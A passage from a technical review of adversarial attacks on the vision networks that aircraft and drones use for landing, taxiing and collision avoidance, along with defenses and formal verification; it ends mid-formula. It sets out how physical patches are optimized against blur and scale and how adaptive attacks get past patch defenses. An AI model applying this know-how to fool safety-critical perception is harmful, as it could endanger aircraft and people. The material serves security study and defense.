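### What the camera sees on approach

Suppose an airliner approaches at 70 meters per second, carrying a camera with the illustrative 3,000-pixel focal length. A ground feature 1 meter wide spans 1 pixel at 3 kilometers (3,000 × 1 / 3,000) and 10 pixels at 300 meters. The aircraft flies the 2,700 meters between those points in about 39 seconds.

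Most of the growth comes at the end. The table assumes a three-degree approach toward a one-meter square that lies flat on the ground:

| Distance | Time since 3 km | Height of aircraft | Size of the square in the image |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3,000 m | 0 s | 157 m | 1 × 0.05 pixels |
| 1,500 m | 21 s | 79 m | 2 × 0.1 pixels |
| 600 m | 34 s | 31 m | 5 × 0.3 pixels |
| 300 m | 39 s | 16 m | 10 × 0.5 pixels |

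The square is less than two pixels wide for more than half of this time, and it reaches ten pixels wide when the aircraft is about four seconds away. The shallow viewing angle also flattens the square, so it becomes one pixel high only when the aircraft is about 160 meters away, or roughly two seconds. To look square from the approach, a pattern would need to be about 19 times as long as it is wide.

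Haze reduces contrast as well. If V is the visibility, defined as the distance at which contrast falls to 5 percent, then:

share of contrast remaining at distance D ≈ e^(−3D/V)

When haze limits visibility to 10 kilometers, a pattern keeps about 41 percent of its contrast when seen from 3 kilometers away and 91 percent from 300 meters. The real runway markings fade by the same proportion, so haze could help or hinder an attacker.

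Motion blur on approach comes mainly from the aircraft's rotation, because the scene straight ahead hardly shifts in the image as the aircraft flies toward it. If turbulence pitches the aircraft at 5 degrees per second, the image shifts by about 260 pixels per second. A 5-millisecond exposure then blurs the image by 1.3 pixels. A 20-millisecond exposure in dim light blurs it by 5 pixels, half the width of a ten-pixel feature.

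For a drone camera pointing straight down, the length of the blur on the ground is speed multiplied by exposure time. At 15 meters per second and 5 milliseconds, the blur is 7.5 centimeters long, so finer details in a patch largely disappear along the direction of flight. *Towards Robust Physical Adversarial Attacks on UAV Object Detection* (2025) simulated blur while optimizing the patch, which favored textures that survive blurring and shifted the design from fine detail toward broad shapes. This increased the attack's success rate under motion blur by 19.2 percent. An attacker can therefore partly compensate for blur, but a broad shape still needs to cover enough pixels, and a distant pattern on a runway does not.

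Image compression also removes fine detail. JPEG, for example, processes an image in blocks of 8 × 8 pixels, so a feature ten pixels wide is barely wider than one block. Compression matters most for drones that send video elsewhere for processing, because a network on board can read the camera's output before it is compressed.

### Does a changing viewpoint stop an attack?

Researchers argued about this question in 2017, using road signs and household objects. Lu, Sibai and colleagues (2017), in *NO Need to Worry about Adversarial Examples in Object Detection*, printed altered photographs of stop signs on office paper and photographed the prints from 0.5 and 1.5 meters. An iterative attack on a YOLO detector reduced the detection rate to 45 percent of the rate for unaltered prints at 0.5 meters, but only to 96 percent at 1.5 meters. They concluded that a car would misread such a sign only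 from a small range of distances. They argued that the phenomenon might be "a curiosity with little practical impact" if nobody could make examples that worked from most viewpoints.

Lu and colleagues found that distance had mixed effects. An FGSM attack on a separate sign classifier became stronger with distance, reducing recognition to 70 percent of normal at 0.5 meters and 23 percent at 1.5 meters. They attributed this to the attack's coarser pattern, which the camera could still resolve from farther away. Distance can therefore change how well an attack works, but moving away does not always weaken it.

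The team also had not designed the perturbations for changing viewpoints. Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues (2017) did this in *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples*, which introduced expectation over transformation, a method that averages over many simulated views. They 3D-printed a turtle with an altered surface and photographed it 100 times from varied viewpoints. The network classified it as a rifle in 82 photographs, as another wrong object in 16, and as a turtle in 2. It classified a similarly altered baseball as an espresso in 59 photographs and as a baseball in 10. It classified unaltered prints of both objects correctly every time.

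This showed that such objects could exist. But the attack was white-box, and the target was a classifier, which names an object without having to find it in a larger scene. *Adversarial Examples that Fool Detectors* (Lu, Sibai and Fabry, December 2017) showed that two standard detectors could also be misled, including by physical objects, although the perturbations had to be large.

Later evidence showed that some attacks survive a changing viewpoint. FlyTrap's umbrellas worked from 12 meters down to half a meter, a 24-fold change in distance. A landing aircraft's distance from the runway changes only tenfold between 3 kilometers and 300 meters, so the range of distances is not an obstacle in itself. Resolution is still an obstacle, because a pattern cannot mislead a network through details the camera does not record.

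### Printed patterns seen from the air

Tests on ground vehicles come closer to aviation distances, with the camera 40 to 120 meters from the target. In May 2026, Woo and Lee's *Digital-to-Physical Transfer of Adversarial Patches for Aerial Vehicle Detection* compared a patch on a car's roof with three strips laid around the car. In digital tests, a YOLO detector's confidence that it had found a car fell by 85.5 percent with the strips and 72.6 percent with the roof patch.

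The order reversed when the patches were printed, with the roof patch working better than the strips. In tests on cars parked in sunlight on the same street, the roof patch reduced the detector's confidence to 25 percent of its normal level for a gray car and 29 percent for a white one. The strips reduced it to 43 and 75 percent. Woo and Lee suggest that the strips work only in the right position relative to the car, and that changing angles and small placement errors disturb that position, while a roof patch moves with the car.

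Woo and Lee credit these printed results to Du and colleagues, and the values and frame counts match, so the two papers report the same physical experiment. It compared the placements on only two cars. The digital ranking of the placements also depends on the measure used. By average precision, the roof patch was already slightly stronger in the digital test, reducing the score from 56.2 to 6.0 percent, compared with 7.5 percent for the strips. There is still a case for testing in print even if the ranking does not reverse between digital and printed tests, because the printed strips were much less effective on the white car than on the gray one.

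The effect of weather training also depends on the measure. Both teams tried simulating rain, fog, snow and changes in brightness while optimizing the patches, and both found that this made the patches reduce confidence less. In the 2026 tests, the roof patch's reduction in confidence fell from 72.6 to 53.8 percent. But patches trained with simulated weather lowered average precision more than those trained without it in all six of that study's comparisons, three of which used simulated weather in the test images. Du and colleagues printed only patches made without weather training, so these experiments do not show whether it would help outdoors.

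Lowering a detector's confidence in a car does not necessarily hide it, because the detector still reports the car if its confidence stays above a threshold. In a car park filmed from 60 meters, roof patches reduced confidence on three cars to 21, 51 and 75 percent of normal. If normal confidence were 0.9 and the threshold 0.5, the cars would score 0.19, 0.46 and 0.68. The detector would miss the first, narrowly miss the second and still report the third.

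Attacks did much worse in *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models*. Hartnett and colleagues filmed a Jeep driving through the California desert, mostly from a drone at 400 feet (122 meters), with printed patches on its roof or on the ground along its route. They ran four versions of a detector on the footage and found no frame in which a patch worked as intended. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) concludes in a summary that the real-world threat from adversarial examples "may be overstated".

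Hartnett and colleagues suspect that scale was the problem, because shrinking a patch to 89.5 percent of its size canceled its effect in one digital test. The printing was probably not the cause, since close-up phone pictures of the patches produced many false detections. Digital patches also worked on the desert images.

The gap between the size at which the patches were optimized and their size in the image was far greater during the flights. The team optimized the smaller patches at 160 pixels wide. If the drone's video had a focal length of 1,500 pixels, which is plausible, a print 1.2 meters wide would have covered only about 15 pixels from 122 meters. The team optimized just one patch for varying scale, and only between half and twice its original size. Du and colleagues used roof patches of similar physical width but optimized them at roughly the size they would have in the image.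 The desert tests are therefore good evidence that a patch can fail when it is optimized at the wrong scale, but they do little to show that patches cannot work from the air. The two studies also used different detectors and heights.

Even some attacks that succeeded digitally in the desert study would not have hidden a vehicle. Against the detector trained on drone images, the larger patch reduced average precision from 0.71 to 0.02, mostly by adding false detections. Average recall, which measures how many of the real vehicles the detector finds, fell only from 0.77 to 0.73.

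### What the attacker needs

Most of these studies assume the attacker knows everything about the network. Shrestha, Pathak and Viegas (2023), in *Towards a Robust Adversarial Patch Attack Against Unmanned Aerial Vehicles Object Detection*, used stored drone images to measure how much this matters. Their patches succeeded up to 80 percent of the time on the network they were designed for and up to 75 to 78 percent on others. The paper's example transfers a patch from the small version of YOLOv5 to the large one, but a manufacturer's unpublished network, trained on private images, could differ much more. Some of the effect also comes from covering part of the target, since random patches reduced the small detector's average precision from 0.66 to 0.40, while adversarial patches reduced it to 0.11. FlyTrap's flights against commercial drones are stronger evidence that keeping a network secret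 offers limited protection.

Access is a larger obstacle at airports. A runway pattern 10 meters wide would have to be about 190 meters long to look square on approach, and fences, patrols and routine runway inspections would make it hard to lay unnoticed. An attacker could more easily put up a board or a light under the approach path, where the land is often outside the airport fence, but it would be away from the markings that the network uses to locate the runway. Hartnett and colleagues add that a realistic attack must be better than simpler alternatives. Someone who wants a car to miss a stop sign can cover the sign with a bag, and someone who can reach a runway unseen could leave an obstacle on it without knowing anything about the aircraft's cameras.

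The time in view also favors attacks on drones. An upright board 5 meters wide would cover at least 20 pixels only during the last 750 meters before the aircraft reached it, which would take about 11 seconds. A person being followed by a drone can choose when to open an umbrella and keep it in view for much longer.

An airliner also has pilots who can intervene, although a small drone may have no one watching. On many instrument approaches, airline pilots must see the runway or its lights by 200 feet (61 meters) above the ground or abandon the landing. On a three-degree path at 70 meters per second, this leaves about 17 seconds before the aiming point. A pilot looking outside could notice that the aircraft was lined up with the grass, though a small error in height or distance might be harder to see. No published attack on a landing or taxiing network appears to have included a pilot, so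 nobody has measured how often one would catch the error. The simulated drivers in the later OpenPilot study prevented only some of the accidents, which suggests that human supervision helps but is not enough.

### Lasers aimed at cockpits

Some people already aim lasers at aircraft. Pilots reported 10,994 laser strikes in 2025, about 30 a day, according to the FAA's *Laser Strikes on Aircraft Drop for Second Year In a Row* (2026). This was 14 percent fewer than in 2024 and below the 2023 record of 13,304 reported in the FAA's *Dangerous Laser Strikes Increase to Highest Numbers* (2024). There were 4,470 reported strikes from January to July 2026, down 24 percent, according to AirPro News' *FAA Reports 24% Drop in Laser Strikes on Aircraft in 2026* (2026). The FAA considers that number "still too high", according to Washenko's *FAA says laser strikes on aircraft fell for the third consecutive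 year* (2026).

In at least one case, someone seems to have kept a laser aimed at aircraft as they moved. KIRO 7's *FBI investigates laser attacks at Yakima airport* (2026) describes more than 19 reports in the first half of 2026 of a green laser shining into the cockpits of aircraft trying to land in Yakima, Washington. Pilots said the light tracked them as they landed.

The figures are weak evidence about cameras. They count only the strikes that pilots saw and chose to report, and they do not show whether the aircraft carried a camera or whether the strike affected it. They also omit unnoticed strikes on drones. Dazzling a pilot takes only brightness, but making a network output a particular wrong position would require much more control over the image. An ordinary laser strike is more likely to saturate the image so that the network finds no runway. Manufacturers can prepare for that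 by testing whether their software detects the loss and hands over control safely.

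## Does training on attacks make aviation networks robust?

Adversarial training can make a network much more resistant to the attacks used in training. It may help far less against attacks designed for the finished network, and nobody appears to have published a test of such attacks on adversarially trained networks for landing, taxiing or collision avoidance. The best evidence comes from car detectors for overhead images.

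### A search inside a search

Ordinary training adjusts a network's parameters, written θ, to make the loss small on the training images. Adversarial training makes the loss small on the worst permitted version of each image:

minimize over θ: the average over (x, y) of max L(f_θ(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

With the parameters fixed, the inner step searches, usually with PGD, for the perturbation δ that raises the loss most. The outer step then adjusts the parameters to lower the loss with δ fixed. Both steps are repeated because the changed network has a new worst perturbation.

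Each PGD step takes about as much computing as a step of ordinary training, so training with ten PGD steps per image takes roughly 11 times as much. Patches take far more, because a single pattern has to work across many images. In *IPG*, Lee, Na and colleagues (2025) needed 49.4 hours to optimize one patch against a YOLO detector by the usual method. Their faster method produced 25 slightly weaker patches in 112.55 hours, or 4.5 hours each. Even at that rate, making a new patch for each of 10,000 training steps would take about five years. Researchers therefore often make the patches in advance, so the attacks don't adapt as the network changes.

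Making a network robust can also reduce its accuracy on ordinary images. In the toy network that estimated cross-track error, the attacker's 1-meter shift equals ε multiplied by the total size of the weights. Training can reduce this shift only by shrinking the weights, which also makes the network less sensitive to faint but useful cues, and these may be nearly all it has for detecting a distant runway or intruder. Wang, Lau and colleagues (2026) cite earlier work in *ARMOR* in which adversarial training reduced accuracy on clean images by up to 20 percent, and a method for object detectors that lowered average precision by 36 percent. When they tried adversarial training themselves, with only 780 aerial images, it was unstable and gave poor results in every test.

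The third drawback is that the protection is narrow. Lee and colleagues warn that a network may resist only patches with the shapes and positions used in training. According to *PBCAT* (2025), researchers have done little adversarial training of object detectors against physical attacks, and the early attempts covered only patches.

### Five clients and seven attacks

The main published test on runway images is *Federated Adversarial Learning for Robust Autonomous Landing Runway Detection*, from Lancaster University. In federated learning, several organizations train copies of a network on their own images and share only the resulting parameter changes. This could suit airlines or manufacturers that don't want to share their recordings.

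The team first trained a network on 35,000 road images, reasoning that lanes and runways look alike. They then simulated five clients, each with 2,800 images from the LARD runway collection. Each client trained on pairs of images, one clean and one attacked. Training penalized differences between the network's internal signals for the two images, and the network used separate normalization statistics for clean and attacked images. Seven digital algorithms, including FGSM and PGD, generated the attacked images.

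| Test images | Trained on pairs, no attack | Trained on pairs, attacked | Trained on clean images only, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2,221 synthetic | 19.5% error | 21.4% error | 43.9% error |
| 103 real | 26.3% error | 29.0% error | 48.5% error |

Training on attacked images roughly halved the error under attack on the synthetic images and cut it by two-fifths on the real ones. This is good evidence that a runway network can learn to resist digital attacks it was trained on.

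But the same seven algorithms produced the attacked images for both training and testing, so the results don't show how the network would handle an unfamiliar attack. The training algorithm also takes the attacked images as a fixed input instead of recomputing them as the network changes, so it omits part of the min-max procedure. The paper doesn't give a perturbation size, so readers can't tell how strong the attacks were. The 103 real images cover 38 runways, and attacking each image seven ways adds no new scenes. The study included no physical attacks.

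The error figures are also hard to relate to flight. Each is an average of the errors in six quantities: the distance along the approach, two path angles, and the aircraft's yaw, pitch and roll. A steady sideways error might not show in that average. If the distance estimate alone were off by 19.5 percent, the error at three kilometers would be 585 meters. This network may therefore be far from ready to guide a landing, even without an attack.

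### A detector that also looks for patches

A different approach is to train the detector to recognize patches. *Robust Object Detection Under Adversarial Patch Attacks in Vision-Based Navigation* (Gu, Yoon and Jafarnejadsani, 2025) adds a "patch" category to a YOLO detector. The resulting system, Ad_YOLO+, is meant to find both the patch and the object underneath it. Other defenses erase or paint over the patch first, which can remove so much of the object that the detector misses it.

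The training images included drone photographs with patches covering 30 percent of the box around each target. Clean images made up 80 percent of each training batch to preserve accuracy on them. In the drone simulator AirSim, a controller used Ad_YOLO+ to follow a car while software pasted a patch onto the car in every frame. Ad_YOLO+ kept the car in view and reached an average precision of 0.71, compared with 0.09 for a smaller, undefended YOLO detector. It processed 18 images per second. Each pass through the training data took 6.23 hours, so the planned 300 passes would take about 78 days on one graphics card.

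Gu and colleagues report 85.4 percent accuracy on clean images and 74.63 percent "provable" accuracy against square patches anywhere in the image. Provable accuracy should mean the share of images for which a mathematical proof shows that no patch in a stated set can cause an error. But the paper gives no such proof, and 74.63 percent also appears in its results as an ordinary mean average precision, so it is safer to read the figure as a score measured on the patches the team tried.

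The paper also calls its attacks "adaptive", meaning only that the software moved and resized the patch to follow the target. The team optimized the patches against ordinary YOLO detectors, not against Ad_YOLO+. A patch reduced average precision by 59 to 91 percent on the size of detector it was made for, but by less than 1 percent on other sizes of the same detector. Some of Ad_YOLO+'s resistance may therefore come from facing patches made for a different network. Ad_YOLO+ also failed to detect patches generated from other image collections, which suggests that it learned to recognize a particular family of patterns.

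### When the attacker knows the defense

In security research, an adaptive attacker is one who knows the defense and optimizes against it. Suppose δ* is the worst perturbation for an undefended network, and g is the defended network. Testing g with δ* can never give a higher loss than the true worst case for g:

L(g(x + δ*), y) ≤ max L(g(x + δ), y), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

A test that reuses old attacks therefore measures the best case for the defense. Suppose retraining the toy network leaves every weight the same size but reverses the sign of 40 percent of them. The old perturbation now pushes 60 percent of the pixels in the harmful direction and 40 percent in the opposite one, so it moves the estimate by only 0.2 meters. The retrained network looks five times as robust, but a new perturbation computed for it still moves the estimate by a full meter.

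*Revisiting Adversarial Patch Defenses on Object Detectors* (Zheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) compared 11 patch defenses, including Ad-YOLO, which Ad_YOLO+ extends. Ad-YOLO raised the average precision for detecting people from 0.31 to 0.63 when the patches were optimized against the undefended detectors. Across the 11 defenses, though, the study found that adaptive attacks could "substantially bypass" the protection, although defenses with complex or random components held up relatively well. The defense that was best at locating patches was not the best at protecting the detector, so Ad_YOLO+'s high score for finding patches is weak evidence of protection. Once the FlyTrap team had adapted their umbrella attack, it also evaded PercepGuard almost every time.

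Wang and colleagues measured the effect of an attacker's knowledge on a detector that finds cars in aerial video of a street. They digitally placed one patch on the car roofs that they had optimized for an undefended detector, and another that they had optimized for the detector under test. The first three columns of figures give the detector's average confidence in the cars, and the usual threshold for reporting a car is 0.50:

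| Training | No patch | Patch made for the undefended detector | Patch made for this detector | Average precision, patch made for this detector |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary images | 0.89 | 0.18 | 0.11 | 0.27 |
| Simulated weather added | 0.96 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.95 |
| Weather and random patches | 0.96 | 0.52 | 0.25 | 0.92 |
| ARMOR | 0.92 | 0.73 | 0.62 | 0.97 |

ARMOR, the team's own method, avoids the computationally intensive inner search. For part of the training, it blacks out everything except the cars so that the detector cannot rely on the background. It also pastes squares of random noise onto the cars, which trains the detector to recognize a car with something on its roof. On footage from a moving drone, the detector trained with ARMOR had a confidence of 0.71 under the adaptive attack, compared with 0.43 for a detector trained with weather alone.

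Even an adaptive attack can be a weak test if the search is poor. Wang and colleagues tried several variations. Starting from random noise instead of the earlier patch reduced ARMOR's average confidence on the street from 0.62 to 0.48, just below the reporting threshold. A better search might reduce it further.

The patches also worked when printed and placed on real car roofs, but ARMOR still reduced their effect. Average confidence was 0.75 for ARMOR and 0.38 for the detector trained with weather alone, though these patches were not designed to beat ARMOR. Without a patch, ARMOR reduced confidence by an amount that depended on the conditions. With motion blur, confidence was 0.65 for ARMOR and 0.95 for the weather-trained detector. Aircraft cameras vibrate and turn, so a developer considering this method would need to measure that loss in flight.

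This is the strongest evidence here for training as a defense, but the main digital test used only 63 images of a single street, taken with the same camera as the training images. Cars seen from above also fill much more of the image than a distant runway or intruder aircraft.

### Does training for fog help against attacks?

Training for bad weather follows a similar recipe without the search for a worst case. *Evaluating the Robustness of Anti-UAV Detection under Controlled Fog Degradation* describes a digital test on video of drones filmed from the ground. The researchers trained one detector on clear images and another on an equal mix of clear and artificially fogged images, then tested both in ten thicknesses of fog:

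| Conditions | Clear-trained average precision | Fog-trained average precision |
|---|---|---|
| Clear sky | 0.567 | 0.515 |
| Lightest fog | 0.373 | 0.496 |
| Moderate fog (fifth level) | 0.088 | 0.408 |
| Thickest fog | 0.022 | 0.093 |

Training on fog lowered the detector's average precision in clear sky by 9.1 percent. The share of detections that were false rose from 2.9 to 5.4 percent, which could matter more than the drop in average precision in a system that triggers avoidance maneuvers. The detector worked far better in light and moderate fog but still failed in the thickest fog. The training and test images had the same artificial fog, which was thickest at the center of the image regardless of distance, so the gains in real fog could be smaller.

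Fog mostly made the detectors miss drones, but the boxes around the drones they did find stayed about as accurate as in clear air. An attack can move a box while the detector's confidence stays high, which fog did not do here.

There is also a mathematical reason to doubt that weather training would stop an attack. Fog changes neighboring pixels in similar ways, while an attacker chooses whether to brighten or darken each one. In the toy network, brightening every pixel equally has no effect, because half the weights are positive and half are negative. A one percent attack still moves the network's estimate by a meter.

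Wang and colleagues found that adding simulated rain, snow, fog and changes in light raised the detector's confidence from 0.18 to 0.36 against the patch made for the undefended detector, but only from 0.11 to 0.14 against the adaptive patch. The detector would still miss most of the cars with the adaptive patch at the usual threshold.

Weather training raised average precision under the adaptive attack from 0.27 to 0.95, which complicates this answer. Average precision depends on whether cars rank above everything else, not on whether their confidence passes 0.50. Weather training apparently lowered the scores of other objects so much that even a car with a confidence of 0.14 usually ranked above them. A lower reporting threshold might therefore have recovered many of the cars on this street. However, it could cause false alarms elsewhere, and an attacker who knew the new threshold could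 optimize for it. Weather training is worth doing for safety, but these results do not justify counting it as a defense against attacks.

### Markings that help the network

A designer can also change what the camera sees. Salman, Ilyas and colleagues (2020), in *Unadversarial Examples*, reversed the attacker's calculation to find patterns that make an object easier for a network to recognize:

minimize over δ: L(f(x + δ), y)

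Designers can instead keep the network fixed and optimize the object's surface. In an AirSim simulation, a drone used a downward-facing camera and a network to estimate the landing pad's position. Researchers optimized the pad's surface for that network and tested landings in conditions including dust and fog. The drone landed faster and more reliably on the optimized pad than on a standard one.

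The team also printed patterns for four household objects and photographed each from 18 positions. Recognition of a toy racing car rose from 22 to 83 percent, and of a toy plane from 67 to 83 percent. In another digital test, patterns covering 5 percent of a photograph raised accuracy by an average of 31.7 percentage points across 15 kinds of image corruption, none of which the team had used to optimize the patterns.

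These experiments date from 2020 and used general image networks, so they do not show how much a current landing system would benefit. Distance would limit the benefit as it limits an attack, so a drone pad seen from directly above is a better candidate than a runway. Airports would also need markings that work for pilots and for every manufacturer's network, but Salman and colleagues optimized theirs for one network at a time.

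An attacker could also misuse a helpful marking by copying it somewhere else. When Salman and colleagues put patterns designed for one kind of object on small photographs of another, the network identified the photographed object 60.3 percent of the time and the pattern's intended object 31.2 percent of the time. Designers of a special landing pad should therefore test whether the same pattern on a nearby roof would attract the drone.

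## What can be proved about a network's resistance to perturbations?

Testing can't prove that no harmful perturbation exists, because a better attack might succeed where others failed. Valentin and colleagues point out that this is why DO-178C, the standard for commercial aircraft software, accepts testing as only one part of verification, yet developers often assess neural networks on held-out images alone. Formal verification looks for a mathematical proof instead. Researchers have obtained such proofs for small aviation networks, but mostly for slight changes to an image or for images that another network generated.

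A verifier answers one question about a network f:

does any input x in the set P give an output f(x) in the set Q?

P contains the permitted inputs, such as every image within ε of a photograph of a truck, and Q contains the forbidden outputs, such as every label except "vehicle". The verifier looks for an input in P that the network maps to an output in Q. If it finds one, that input is a working attack. If it proves that none exists, the network has certified robustness over P. The verifier may also run out of time. A complete verifier would always reach an answer given enough time, but in practice it can handle only small networks. An incomplete verifier simplifies the calculation to handle larger networks, but sometimes cannot reach an answer.

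### Carrying an interval through a network

The simplest method, interval bound propagation, replaces each pixel value with a range and calculates the range of every later value. Take a ReLU neuron, which outputs a weighted sum of its inputs, or zero if the sum is negative:

n = max(0, 2a − 3b + 0.5)

Suppose a neuron outputs n = max(0, 2a − 3b + 0.5), where pixel a can lie between 0.4 and 0.6 and pixel b between 0.3 and 0.5. Then 2a lies between 0.8 and 1.2, and −3b between −1.5 and −0.9. Adding the lower ends and the constant gives −0.2, and adding the upper ends and the constant gives 0.8. The neuron turns negative sums into zero, so this one calculation shows that n lies between 0 and 0.8 for every combination of a and b in those ranges.

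The range is exact so far, but it becomes too wide in the next layer. Let a second neuron be m = max(0, 2a − 3b + 0.7), which lies between 0 and 1.0, and let the next layer calculate m − n. The interval rules subtract the highest n from the lowest m and the lowest n from the highest m, which gives a range from −0.8 to 1.0. But both neurons depend on the same pixels, so m − n is always between 0 and 0.2. The calculated range is nine times as wide as the true one.

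Each layer adds more of this slack, and later weights can magnify it. In a deep network, the final range may include forbidden outputs that the network can never produce, so the proof fails even though the network is robust. Tighter methods, such as CROWN, bound each neuron with linear functions of the original pixels, which preserves some of the relationship between neurons' values. Verifiers can also split P into smaller pieces and check each separately. Both approaches take more computation.

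### A classifier for objects on the taxiway

Researchers from Airbus and the Hebrew University applied a complete verifier to a prototype network that identifies objects seen from a taxiing aircraft (Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues, 2024, *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*). The network sorts 32 × 32 pixel grayscale images into aircraft, vehicle, person or no object. It has about 8,000 ReLU neurons and classified 1,145 of 1,342 test images correctly, or 85.3 percent.

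The team tried to prove that each correctly classified image would keep its label under three kinds of change. Noise changes each pixel independently by up to ε. A brightness shift adds the same number to every pixel. A contrast change multiplies each pixel's difference from a fixed mean brightness by the same factor. The verifier, Marabou, had up to 6.25 hours for each question and 80 hours for each image. In the noise and brightness tests, 48 images exceeded the 80-hour limit, so those results cover the other 1,097.

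| Largest change | Proved robust | Attack found | Undecided |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness, 0.1 | 98% | 2% | 0% |
| Brightness, 0.5 | 87% | 13% | 0% |
| Contrast, 10% | 96% | 4% | 0% |
| Contrast, 50% | 73% | 27% | 0% |
| Noise, 0.05 | 21% | 30% | 49% |
| Noise, 0.1 | 1% | 76% | 23% |

Some of this difference follows from the definitions. A brightness shift has one adjustable number, while noise has 1,024, one per pixel. Every brightness shift of up to 0.05 is also in the noise set for ε = 0.05, so noise of a given size must be at least as harmful. But the gap is much larger than the definitions require, because noise of 0.05 changed the label of more than twice as many images as a brightness shift of up to 0.5.

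Elboher and colleagues find it reassuring that the network is more robust to changes in brightness and contrast than to noise, since brightness and contrast are hard to predict outdoors. The noise result is more a warning about deliberate attacks than about ordinary camera noise, because the verifier searches for the single most harmful pattern.

Verifying resistance to changes in brightness or contrast was also easier. The team added a first layer in which a single input controls the brightness or contrast of the whole image, so the verifier had only one unknown. This does not work for contrast and noise together, because the calculation would multiply two unknowns and such verifiers usually support only linear operations. The team saved further time by reusing answers, since a proof for a large change also covers every smaller one, and an attack within a small limit also works within a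 larger one. This settled nearly 60 percent of the questions without running the verifier.

Each proof covers only images close to one test image, so it doesn't show that the network is robust on a new photograph or on the images it already gets wrong. The 235 images on which the network was proved robust to noise of 0.05 make up 17.5 percent of the full test set. Airbus does not plan to use this network in its products and is developing more robust ones.

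### Bounding a runway box

A runway detector outputs a box, so a proof needs a limit on how wrong the box may be. Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues (2024), in *Verification for Object Detection*, measure this with the overlap ratio used in average precision (the area two boxes share divided by the total area they cover). Their method, IBP IoU, first uses an existing verifier to find a range for each of the box's four coordinates. It then calculates the lowest possible overlap ratio within those ranges.

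Applying the interval rules to the overlap formula underestimates the minimum overlap, because the same coordinates appear in the formula several times. Suppose the true box runs from 0 to 40 pixels across, the predicted left edge lies between −2 and 2, the predicted right edge lies between 38 and 42, and the height is exact. The interval rules give a shared width of at least 36 pixels and a total width of at most 48, so the minimum overlap is 36 / 48, or 0.75. But no single box has both of those widths. The lowest possible overlap is actually 36 / 40, or 0.90, for a box from 2 to 38.

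IBP IoU finds this exact minimum. The overlap rises as an edge moves toward its true position, wherever the other edges are, so the worst box must have every edge at one end of its range. A box has four edges, so there are only 16 combinations to check.

The team tested the method on 40 synthetic LARD images of Reykjavík's domestic airport, taken between about 600 and 2,000 meters from the runway. A small network placed one box in each 256 × 256 pixel image. The table gives the share of boxes that provably kept an overlap of at least 0.5, using CROWN for the first step:

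| Largest change | Interval rules for overlap | Exact minimum |
|---|---|---|
| Noise, 0.0004 | 25.0% | 97.2% |
| Noise, 0.0006 | 2.8% | 75.0% |
| Noise, 0.0008 | 0% | 27.8% |
| Brightness, 0.004 | 77.8% | 94.4% |
| Brightness, 0.008 | 11.1% | 66.7% |

The team could not prove that any box was stable when it used plain interval propagation for the first step. The better bounds helped greatly, but the perturbations are tiny. If brightness runs from 0 to 1, noise of 0.0008 is a fifth of one step in an ordinary digital image, and rounding a pixel to the nearest step can change it by more than that. The overlap limit of 0.5, the loosest threshold used in average precision, also allows large errors in distance.

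In a landing system like Daedalean's, a second network marks the runway's corners inside the box drawn by the first. Bougacha and colleagues note that Kouvaros and colleagues have applied formal verification to networks of this kind. Cohen and colleagues compared results for the two networks. All the tested images passed with noise of up to 0.0002 for the box detector, but only up to 0.00000001 for the corner network. They take the smaller number as the limit for the whole chain, which they call a "naive combination". This limit is too generous because the corner network's proof assumes that the crop stays in the same place, and noise that moves the box by a few pixels gives the second network a different image.

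### Proofs about camera movement

Limits on pixel changes describe camera movement badly. When a camera turns, a white marking may land where there was dark pavement, changing a pixel from perhaps 0.3 to 0.9. A noise set with ε = 0.6 would include the turned image but also a plain gray image with no runway in it, so no useful network could keep the same answer for every image in the set.

*Lipschitz Optimization for Formal Verification of Homographies* (Durand, Gariel and colleagues, 2026) instead defines P by the camera's movement. The work comes from the aircraft developer Joby Aviation and the verification company Safe Intelligence. For a flat surface such as a runway, geometry determines the new position of every point from the camera's movement, so each pixel's brightness is a function of, for example, the yaw angle.

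A proof is possible because a limit called a Lipschitz constant bounds how fast a pixel's brightness can change with angle. If the brightness changes by at most 0.2 per degree and software samples it every 0.1 degrees, every angle is within 0.05 degrees of a sample, so the brightness there differs from the sampled value by at most 0.2 × 0.05 = 0.01. Durand and colleagues calculate the limit from the geometry, draw straight-line bounds above and below the samples, and move them outward until they must contain every value. A complete verifier then checks the network against those bounds.

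They tried this on a network that judges whether the runway is visible, which could help a pilot decide whether to continue an approach. They could certify only 16 percent of the test images for camera shifts of up to 10 centimeters, and 1 percent for rotations of up to 1 degree. An aircraft approaching at 70 meters per second travels 10 centimeters in less than two milliseconds. The network may still be robust on some of the other images, because the bounds also include images that no camera movement would produce. The developers had not trained the network for robustness, so these results are weak evidence about what a better-trained one could achieve.

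The August 2026 study by Theau and Ducoffe rotated images and traced the error through the detector, the corners and the pose calculation. It uses related mathematics but does not prove robustness, because it samples the landing chain as a black box without knowing how fast the position error can change between samples. The search is certain to approach the worst case only if it runs indefinitely and the error changes smoothly. The error jumps when the detector switches to a different box or misses the runway, so the guarantee may not hold in the cases that matter most.

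Within ten rounds, the search narrowed the area under consideration by more than 80 percent. The paper describes the discarded regions as "mathematically safe", but without a known Lipschitz constant, their safety is an assumption. Theau and Ducoffe plan to have exact verifiers examine the remaining regions, which would still leave the discarded ones unproved. The search can show that a system is not robust, however, because the failures it finds are real.

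### Replacing the camera with an image generator

All these methods examine one image at a time. Proving that an aircraft will stay on the runway requires a set of images for every position it might reach, and nobody can write down a formula for all images that look like a runway. Katz and colleagues instead trained an image generator on 10,000 images from the X-Plane simulator, all from one 200-meter stretch of runway. The generator's inputs are the aircraft's cross-track error, its heading error and two numbers that account for other variation, such as whether a centerline dash is in view.

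The team connected the generator's output to the small version of TaxiNet. The result is a single network with four inputs instead of 128 pixels, which is small enough to verify. They divided the possible positions and headings into 16,384 cells, each about 17 centimeters wide and half a degree across. For each cell c, a verifier found the sharpest left and right steering commands that any generated image could produce, and the motion equations gave every cell c′ that the aircraft might enter next. Software then worked backward from the cells beyond the runway edge:

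F(c) = the largest F(c′) over all cells c′ that the aircraft might enter from c

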